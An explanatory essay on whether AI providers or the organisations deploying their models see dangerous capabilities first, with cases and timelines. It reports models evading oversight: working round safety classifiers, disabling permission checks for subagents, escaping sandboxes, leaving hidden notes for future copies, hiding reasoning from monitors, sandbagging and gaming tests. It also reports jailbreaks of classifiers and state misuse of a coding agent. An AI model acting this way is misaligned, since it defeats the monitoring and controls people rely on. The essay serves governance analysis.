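# Frontier-risk visibility: who sees dangerous AI capabilities first, and who should hold the duties

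## Who are the provider and the operator, and what can each of them see?

In AI governance, frontier-risk visibility is how early and how well a party can see danger in a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A *dangerous capability* is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company that trains a model and makes it available to others is its *provider*. An organisation that uses the model in its own service or work is an *operator* ("deployer" in European Union law). Because providers test their models before customers can use them, a provider may know of a dangerous capability before the banks, hospitals and public bodies that will later run the model.

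The phrase "frontier-risk visibility" comes from Zexun Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (June 2026), which asks whether final authority over what AI systems do inside organisations should belong to the provider of the most capable models or to the organisation that deploys them (the operator). Wang compares the two on six criteria (the text announces five but lists six). Five of these are whether the party with authority also bears the consequences, can take account of local circumstances, can govern across software from several suppliers, leaves a record that stands up to later scrutiny, and avoids adding power to an already concentrated industry. The other is frontier-risk visibility, the only one on which Wang rates the provider ahead. Wang assumes, without offering measurements, that providers can "often" see model-level danger earlier than operators.

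The criterion can be used to argue that the provider should govern because it sees the danger first. Wang accepts much of the premise but denies that the conclusion follows for ordinary business decisions. The argument also has a gap, because a company can know of a danger first without having a duty to act, and can have that duty without having the authority to decide for everyone else.

### A bank and the companies behind its agent

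Suppose a regional bank wants an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices and prepare the payments. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. The scenario is realistic. Ni (2026) reports in *'Stop prompting, start delegating': Anthropic exec to banks* that the head of banking at Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, told the New York Banking Summit that the future lay in agents working autonomously alongside employees. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that forecast, but it is making the case directly to banks.

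The bank does not hold a copy of the model. Its software sends text over the internet to the provider's servers and receives text back, through an interface that programmers call an API. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe this arrangement as "AI as a Service": customers submit inputs and get outputs, without necessarily having any insight into the model's workings. (An *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, would give the bank more to inspect. Neumann and Singh point out that the software around such a model can remain just as opaque.)

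A model cannot pay an invoice on its own. It needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The harness passes the task to the model, the model outputs a request, such as to look up a supplier, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the payment is ready. The bank can write the harness itself, rent it from the provider, or buy it from a *downstream developer*, a firm that trains the model further on its own data or builds a product on it.

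Real supply chains have many more members. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and cloud companies to application builders and their customers. The paper calls one organisation upstream of another if the first supplies something that materially enables the second's AI work. The map is incomplete because private deals leave no public documents, but it shows why provider and operator are best understood as roles, several of which one organisation can hold. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot.

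The bank can also hold two roles. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how information flows when a bank builds a hiring application on another company's model. The bank's software side receives documentation from the model's provider. The human resources department receives the application with instructions for use, monitors its output and answers to the applicants. Knowledge about the model therefore has to pass from the software side to human resources, which acts on the results.

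*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models the chain as a graph in which points are models or datasets and arrows are dependencies. A party in the chain usually knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and rarely anything further back. It cannot see interactions among components further upstream than it can trace. A bank that buys its invoice agent from a vendor may know the vendor and the model's name, but not what the vendor's training data had in common with the provider's. The bank also cannot undo changes made upstream, so an updated model can break its product overnight.

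The provider also has a poor view of what customers have built because, as Neumann and Singh observe, each party typically sees only the components it manages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that no single actor has the complete picture, and that users understand their own use best but may not know of failures that others found further up the chain. Both sources argue from the structure of the industry and do not measure what a particular bank or provider knew at a particular time.

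### From the training run to the bank's payments desk

During training, only the provider's staff can reach the model, so the bank can't observe it yet. The staff have the training data, the saved intermediate versions and the records of how the model behaves as it learns. In August 2026 OpenAI described the monitoring it had set up for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Monitors covered every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. They evaluated its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and could trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity.

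Next, the provider runs its own *capability evaluations*, which are structured tests of whether a model has a given dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, testers might give the model a set of tools and a program with a known flaw, then score whether it produces a working attack. The provider compares the results with a *capability threshold*, a level fixed in advance at which it has said it will add protections or hold back release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra, from September 2026, describes a model at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and develop new attacks on them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold.

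The protections, known as *safeguards*, limit what users can get from a model. They include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and restricted access. Some are hard to notice from outside. For example, Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 that trigger the security controls go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. A bank that tests Fable 5 on security tasks may therefore be partly testing Opus 4.8.

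Many models are then used inside the company that made them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define *internal deployment* as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The internal version often differs from the one customers will get. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models are released to the public after internal use, while others are never released. It also notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release.

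There is disagreement about which models count as internally deployed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work for the provider, such as AI research or maintaining training systems, even if the public can also use it. This wider definition seems more useful here because outsiders can test a public model as much as they like and still learn nothing about what it does inside the provider's own systems, or with what permissions.

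Internal use gives the provider a kind of evidence that tests do not. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its model Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on reports from pilot use and on automated monitoring, alongside the formal tests. Outsiders can see least at this stage. A public release produces user reports, independent research and press coverage whether or not the company wants them. Internal use, as Kwon and Casper stress, produces no such signals, so the public and governments depend largely on what the company discloses.

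Before release, a provider may give access to a few outside testers, who can see more than any customer but only what the provider chooses to show them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that sort harmful requests from harmless ones. The government testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

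The first operators gain access when a provider makes a limited release. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported on 20 April 2026 that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to the partners in its Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan was a partner, and Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs confirmed that they also had access. Several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. OpenAI announced a similar restriction on some uses of a single model, Astra. A group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and wider defensive use would follow through an access programme named Daybreak Blue.

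The regional bank has no access to Mythos, but it can learn about the model from larger banks. By 12 May the large American banks were finding hundreds to thousands of low and moderate weaknesses in their own systems, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. They had also learned that Mythos was expert at chaining minor weaknesses into a serious one, and they were sharing what they learned with smaller banks that lacked access. Those smaller banks faced other obstacles besides permission. Mythos cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Opus 4.7, and one source said that smaller banks lacked the computing power to use it. Knowledge of the model therefore passed from the provider through testers and large banks to small banks, which got it from their competitors.

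The regional bank can call a model itself only once the model is generally released. By then it can usually read a *system card*, the report in which a provider publishes a model's test results and safeguards. The Mythos Preview system card covers external testing, an assessment of the model's own conduct, and cybersecurity tests, including one on the Firefox browser. The bank can also run its own trials, but it runs them with the model's safeguards in place, so it learns little from a refusal about what the model could do without them.

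Then the bank connects the agent to its supplier database and payment system, and much of the advantage shifts from the provider to the bank. The bank can now see which tools the agent used, what the records contained and who approved the result. In Wang's account, the provider sees a command or a step in a workflow, but not the business consequences. The bank will also be reluctant to share what the provider can't see. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks and other companies fear that proprietary knowledge shared with model developers could help train future competitors.

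*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is combined with a particular agent design, set of tools and environment. It describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is one anecdote and the losses were trivial, but they came after Anthropic had already watched the system work in its own offices.

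### Capability, safeguards and setting

"Seeing the danger" can mean knowing any of three things. Suppose the bank's agent proposes to pay a supplier $40,000 into an account the bank has never used.

The provider's evaluations and internal use give it the earliest and fullest evidence of what the model can do, including whether someone attacking the bank could use it to find a flaw in the payment software and write the code to exploit it.

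Another question is how well the safeguards hold. A criminal might hide instructions in a forged invoice or ask the model directly for help with an attack, and the filters might not stop it. The provider designed the safeguards and has test results for them, but its advantage in knowledge is less certain here because the government testers found holes that the companies had not closed.

The last is what a given act means in its setting. For a payment, this depends on whether the supplier has really changed its bank, whether the sum matches the contract, and who has to sign. Wang lists similar facts for a document sent to an outside party: whether the destination is public or restricted, whether the account is corporate or personal, and whether the organisation has approved the recipient. The bank has the facts about the payment or can find them out, but the provider's evaluations could not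 contain them because they are specific to this supplier and this payment.

Knowing what a model is capable of doesn't tell you whether a particular action will cause harm. A model with no dangerous capabilities can send $40,000 to a thief, and one above the Critical threshold can pay a legitimate invoice without harming anyone. Some dangers can be seen only when the parties combine what they know. For example, Anthropic knew that Mythos could find and combine software flaws, while the banks knew which of their systems were old and which ones their customers couldn't do without.

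## Why can a provider see a dangerous capability before its customers do?

A provider's advantage begins during training, when its staff can test saved intermediate versions of a model, known as snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model, reports that the company tests several snapshots during training, then judges the risk from both the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. A customer gets only the released version, so they can't tell whether a skill grew steadily or jumped in the last few weeks of training.

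Employees also use models before release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that before OpenAI widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, the company evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release for software migrations that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "otherwise-infeasible". Such use shows providers how a model behaves on long, messy tasks, and it leaves records they can use later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal Codex traffic.

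By the time customers begin testing a model, the provider's staff may already be learning from its successor. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate concerned a newer internal model than the one Anthropic was then releasing.

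### What the safeguards hide

Early access is more useful because the staff can do more with the model than customers can. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With *black-box* access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal quantities, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next pieces of text. *White-box* access opens everything, including the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and the option to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

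An ordinary customer has black-box access with the safeguards switched on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add that request limits can leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics. A provider can switch off the safeguards and lift the limits. It can also read the model's reasoning, which helps it tell whether the model can't do a task or just won't.

Anthropic's paired releases, Fable and Mythos, illustrate the difference. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8, as they did with Fable 5, while blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

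Suppose an operator gives Fable 100 exploit-writing tasks, and the safeguards block 60 of them, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. If Fable without safeguards would solve 90% of such tasks and Opus 4.8 would solve 40%, the operator records 36 successes from Fable and 24 from Opus. (These numbers are invented.) The combined score is 60%, well below the 90% Fable would score without safeguards. Anthropic can avoid this problem by turning the safeguards off, as it did with Opus 5.5 in a test of whether models could rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities.

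Even the provider's view is imperfect, because removing a model's safeguards does not guarantee an accurate measurement. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic also thinks some of the errors its expert testers noticed, such as overconfident plans, may be more pronounced in that version. For its wider assessment of the model's conduct, Anthropic also analysed the model's internals and looked for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

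Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos with looser safeguards in cybersecurity or biology, but they are still testing a version that the provider has chosen and finished.

### Money, specialists and old models

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) observes that training frontier models costs so much that only a few companies do it, and that safety work is now done mainly at those companies. What a model can do depends partly on how much computing time it gets, what tools it has and how hard someone works to get results. The paper reports that developers are therefore moving from asking what a model is capable of to asking what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. Testing can be expensive too, because a tester may have to spend as much as a well-funded attacker would to find out what that attacker could do.

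The tests of Mythos 5.1 also needed people whom a regional bank does not employ. In one exercise, Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group paired five biologists holding doctorates with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The exercise tested whether generalists with the model could match leading specialists, and the independent experts who graded the plans could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. For another test, on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic had a benchmark from 57 human participants drawn from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

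Governments hold classified material that providers cannot buy, such as undisclosed software flaws and data on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model combined with this material could have abilities the developer never measured, and they suggest that developers work with authorities to improve their tests. A provider with such a partnership can detect more dangerous capabilities than one without it, though part of that knowledge then belongs to the government.

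Providers can also compare each new model with their older ones. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox* (an enclosed computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Any one of these figures would be hard to interpret alone, but together they show a large drop in this behavior. They don't show whether the newest model would behave as well outside a test.

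An operator can compare successive models too, but the safeguards change along with the models. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If the newer model scored higher on a bank's security test, the bank could not easily tell whether the model had become more capable or the filter had blocked fewer requests.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones also saves the provider work. Anthropic may skip expensive trials with human participants for models that don't advance the frontier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. For Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5 and applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. Relying on comparison is sensible if the earlier judgement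 was right, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to the later model.

Changing a test can also change how models rank on it. Anthropic recently updated one of its virology tests so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but the new version reversed their order, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems fair. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between model generations on this test is therefore very weak evidence of a difference in capability.

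### One evaluation, from threat model to safeguards

The tests of Mythos 5.1 for help with biological weapons show how a provider gets from a worry to a decision.

Anthropic starts with a threat model that defines who might do what with the model's help. Category CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 covers a model that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a *novel* weapon. These definitions determine what a test has to measure. A single alarming answer is not enough for either category, so Anthropic studies how much the model helps throughout long projects that can fail at many points.

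For CB-1, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test. In two long tasks, developed with outside firms including SecureBio, the model had to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consisted of multiple-choice questions, some about images. In the last test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by companies that make genes to order. Experts also worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert).

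Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model for several of these tests, because a refusal is scored the same as a lack of knowledge. The human testers generally also had the model's extended reasoning, web search and research tools. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had already surveyed how companies test, and its list included helpful-only variants, tools, harnesses, extended reasoning, human baselines and score thresholds.

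Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the VCT it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse on the DNA test, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. The lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires success on all ten. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work in a laboratory. The biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and another gave it 0.

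A score of 0.80 on a virology task shows notable skill, but none of these scores is itself the CB-1 threshold, so someone still has to judge what a person with a science degree and bad intentions could do with the model. In the summary of its card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, it says it is hard to be fully confident about this and treats the model as having them as a precaution. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch.

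Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is the least transparent step. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 also falls short of CB-2, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz seems right to ask what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

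Someone with every published score still could not work out where Anthropic would have set the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, attributes this to the decision depending on evaluations that take a lot of human labour.

For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that check requests in real time, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. It did not choose safeguards by threshold alone. Although it had decided that the new model did not reach CB-2, it kept the wider restrictions on research biology that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

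OpenAI follows a similar sequence. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels, followed by sections on threat modelling and safeguards. After GPT-6.2 reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened its default restrictions, and Infobae reports that the company acknowledged this would hinder legitimate security research.

An operator with ordinary API access could repeat some of this work:

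| Step | Could the operator repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes. It can adopt Anthropic's published definitions or write its own. |
| Test tasks | Partly. It can write tasks or commission them, but expert panels and human trials are expensive. |
| Elicitation | Partly. It can add tools, search and a better harness, but it cannot remove the provider's safeguards or test earlier snapshots. |
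| Score | Yes, for automated tests. The result describes the model and its safeguards together. |
| Comparison with the threshold | Partly. It can use published benchmarks, but it lacks the unpublished evidence behind the provider's judgement. |
| Decision on safeguards | Only for its own service. It can add filters, restrict tools or decline to use the model. |

A modest version of the exercise is still worthwhile for the bank with the invoice agent. The bank can define a threat (a forged invoice that redirects a payment), write test invoices, run the agent with its real tools in a test environment, and decide what failure rate it will accept. This tests the system the bank will use, but it won't show whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

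### Rare behaviour and many customers

After release, a provider can also see activity across its customers, while a customer such as a bank can see only its own. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions.

The advantage is greatest for rare behaviour. Suppose that once in every 100,000 interactions a model switches off a permission check in order to finish its task. Write p for the chance that this happens in one interaction. The chance that it does *not* happen is 1 − p, and the chance that it never happens in n independent interactions is (1 − p)^n. An operator with n interactions therefore has this chance of meeting the behaviour at least once:

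1 − (1 − p)^n

If each interaction independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a dangerous capability, an operator with 10,000 interactions has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one case. A provider serving 1,000 operators of that size handles 10 million interactions and expects 100 cases.

Those 100 cases are spread so thinly that about 905 of the 1,000 operators never see the behaviour, about 90 see it once, and only about 5 see it more than once. An operator with one strange log entry may reasonably take it for a glitch, but the provider can compare all 100 entries and look for a common cause. An operator would need about 300,000 interactions, thirty times its traffic, to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. Ten operators that shared their records would have a 63% chance of finding at least one case.

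Anthropic has found roughly this kind of behaviour while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked round safety classifiers or broken permission controls and, very rarely, launched subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's individual outputs). If the rate were 1 in 10,000, an operator with 10,000 interactions would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, so the provider's advantage shrinks quickly as behaviour becomes more common.

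The calculation assumes that cases are independent and equally likely at every operator. In practice they may cluster, because one harness provokes the behaviour or one criminal repeats a trick that works. Suppose all 100 expected cases fall on ten operators with an unusual payment tool. Each of the ten expects ten cases, about one in every 1,000 interactions, and is almost certain to notice something if it is looking, while the other 990 see none. The provider's expected total is still 100, but an affected operator might recognise the problem first.

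The provider also needs logs that it has kept and is allowed to read. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers must agree to 30-day data retention to use Fable. If a contract forbids retention, the provider may have nothing to examine later. Customers can also get Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Depending on the agreement, the cloud company may hold the records instead of the provider. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the provider has no logs unless the operator sends them.

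Losing some logs need not matter much if the remaining logs are a random sample. A provider that could read only a random tenth of the traffic would still expect to see ten cases, and its chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. But the missing logs are unlikely to be random. Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to demand strict data terms, so the provider may be unable to see the traffic where a failure would do the most harm.

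Somebody, or some monitoring system, must also recognise the behaviour. Across 10 million interactions, a monitor that catches all 100 real cases but wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 100 would be real. Staff who don't know what they are looking for could easily dismiss the real cases. Some dangerous capabilities don't appear in the logs at all. If no customer has asked a model to design a pathogen, even ten million ordinary conversations won't show whether it can, so the provider has to test for it.

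## How early have providers detected dangerous capabilities?

Three dates matter in each case: the day the provider's staff first had evidence of a dangerous capability (K, for known), the day the public heard of it (P, for public) and the day customers could use the model (A, for access). The provider's head start over its customers is A − K, and the warning operators get is A − P. A provider that found a capability on 1 March, announced it on 20 March and released the model on 30 March would have a 29-day head start and give operators 10 days' warning.

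Providers disclose when they announced a dangerous capability (P) and when customers got access to it (A), but hardly ever when they found it (K). A company can't announce a finding before making it, so the head start (A − K) is at least as long as the warning (A − P). The head start can be negative if customers, or criminals posing as customers, use a capability before the provider notices it.

### Findings published on release day

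Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and published its test report the same day. According to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025), the report included the conclusions of Apollo Research, an outside institute that had advised against deploying an early version. Apollo had found the model trying to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though it thought these attempts would probably have failed. Anthropic added safeguards and monitoring to the version it released. Although the findings concerned the model's conduct more than its capabilities, they show that Apollo knew of the problem before the launch, while customers could first read about it on the day the model became available.

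OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks using a web browser and a computer. On 17 July 2025, the company released it and announced that it was treating the model as High in biology, the level below Critical. A model at that level could meaningfully help people with little training make a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. A month earlier, it had said publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, so operators had some notice of the general danger, but didn't know which model would pose it or when.

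On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. As before, it did so as a precaution and on the day of release. This was OpenAI's first launch at that level in cybersecurity.

In both OpenAI cases, A − P is zero. OpenAI must have known something earlier, because testing a model, choosing safeguards and writing a system card all take time, but it did not disclose when its staff first saw the worrying results.

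This lack of warning hurts an operator more as a target of other users than as a user of the model. As a user, the regional bank can keep a new model away from its invoices until its security review is finished, even if that takes three weeks. But if the model makes payment software easier to attack, the bank needs the warning before release, because afterwards attackers can start work as soon as the bank does.

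### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too powerful to release widely yet. Mint reports that the company called the model's capabilities "substantially beyond those of any model we have previously trained". Anthropic also said Mythos had found serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

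Anthropic's staff must have known of the capability some time before 7 April, because by then they had used the model on a great deal of software and recruited partners for Project Glasswing, the defensive programme the company announced that day. The partners got access with the announcement, so the public had no warning before the first outside organisations could use the model. Other operators had about two months' warning before ordinary customers could get the nearest equivalent, Fable 5.

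There were reasons to doubt the announcement. As Mint points out, Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and it stood to gain if people believed the results. In 2019 OpenAI had also declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year without disaster. OpenAI's research director at the time was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

Mint nevertheless took the warning seriously, partly because the claims were so grave and partly because other companies joined Glasswing, including Google, a direct competitor. Google's participation is some evidence for the claims, since it has no obvious reason to advertise a rival's product. That evidence is weaker because Anthropic was covering the first $100 million of the programme's costs, and a software company might accept a subsidised chance to check its own code even if it thought the claims exaggerated.

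The UK AI Security Institute, which neither built nor sells Mythos Preview, provided better evidence. It tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and the model completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% if the attempts were independent). A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with staff watching it.

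Such an ability can seem to arrive suddenly because a model must get through every step to finish the attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability s, so that the chance of finishing is s^32. A 30% success rate for the whole attack then requires s to be about 0.963. The model would finish only about 3% of attempts if s were 0.90, and about 52% if s were 0.98. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that an improvement of a few percentage points on each step can turn a rare success into a common one.

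This affects how early a provider notices a dangerous capability. With s at 0.90, testers running ten attempts would have only about a 29% chance of seeing a finished attack. If they counted only finished attacks, they would probably record zero and might conclude that the danger was far off. If they also recorded how many steps each attempt completed, they could see the model getting closer to finishing an attack.

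### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave more public warning with GPT-6 Astra than with its earlier models. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it began the rollout to selected customers. This gave operators 27 days from the first warning, but only 2 from the definite finding. OpenAI has not disclosed when its staff first saw the evidence behind either statement.

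"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than it may sound. It means that the company's evidence was not good enough to exclude the possibility, so the statement would have been correct even if Astra had fallen short of Critical. Its advantage is that the company can make it early. A bank that acted on it had almost four weeks to bring forward its security updates, while a bank that waited for certainty had until Thursday.

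Customers who got Astra on 3 September did not get every capability OpenAI had measured, because the company at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Customers can therefore get a model before they get its most dangerous abilities. That delay helps protect a bank from attackers only to the extent that the safeguards restricting those abilities work.

OpenAI reached Critical in cybersecurity 208 days after it first treated a launch as High. That interval shows roughly how long operators had to prepare. A bank that began a one-year security overhaul the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released would have been a little over halfway through when OpenAI announced that Astra was at Critical. The interval doesn't measure how fast the capability grew, because the February designation was precautionary.

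Astra's capability does not rest on OpenAI's word alone, because the UK AI Security Institute later published tests of a pre-release version.

### An espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed after release

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over about ten days its staff investigated, banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. On 13 November the company published a report that attributed the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number.

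Here A − K is negative, because the attackers were using the model before Anthropic knew what they were doing with it. The size of the gap is unclear. Anthropic learned about this use by watching what customers did, whatever it had already learned from testing the model before release.

The provider was still the one that raised the alarm, which fits the earlier point about who can see activity across many accounts. An individual target could have seen at most an intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic could see that one group was targeting about thirty organisations with the same tool. Some targets may have noticed on their own and kept quiet, so we can't tell from the public account who was first in every case.

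Affected organisations heard within days or weeks, and everyone else about two months after the first detection. Part of that delay is easy to defend, since an early announcement could have tipped off the attackers during the investigation. The rest of the delay, until November, is harder to explain. Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same group in their own records, and some security researchers criticised it for this. Outsiders therefore depend largely on Anthropic's account of who the attackers were and how much they relied on Claude.

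### What employees said about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies had unreleased models too powerful to release safely. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, the report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

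The sources had two main worries. The first was that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach a capable model to game the tests or get round restrictions to score higher. The second was that the most advanced internal models increasingly hid their reasoning and gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the second worry is well founded, it threatens providers' own ability to detect dangerous capabilities, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main advantages their staff have over customers.

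As evidence of what the models could do, Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the internal models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

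The report is hard to place on a timeline because it gives no test score, threshold or date of first detection. The nearest thing to a date comes from AI commentator Andrew Curran, who, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, thinks attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to change in June, as models became more persistent and did more in internal tests. If he is right, staff were worried roughly five months before the public heard of it, but this is one person's impression of his acquaintances.

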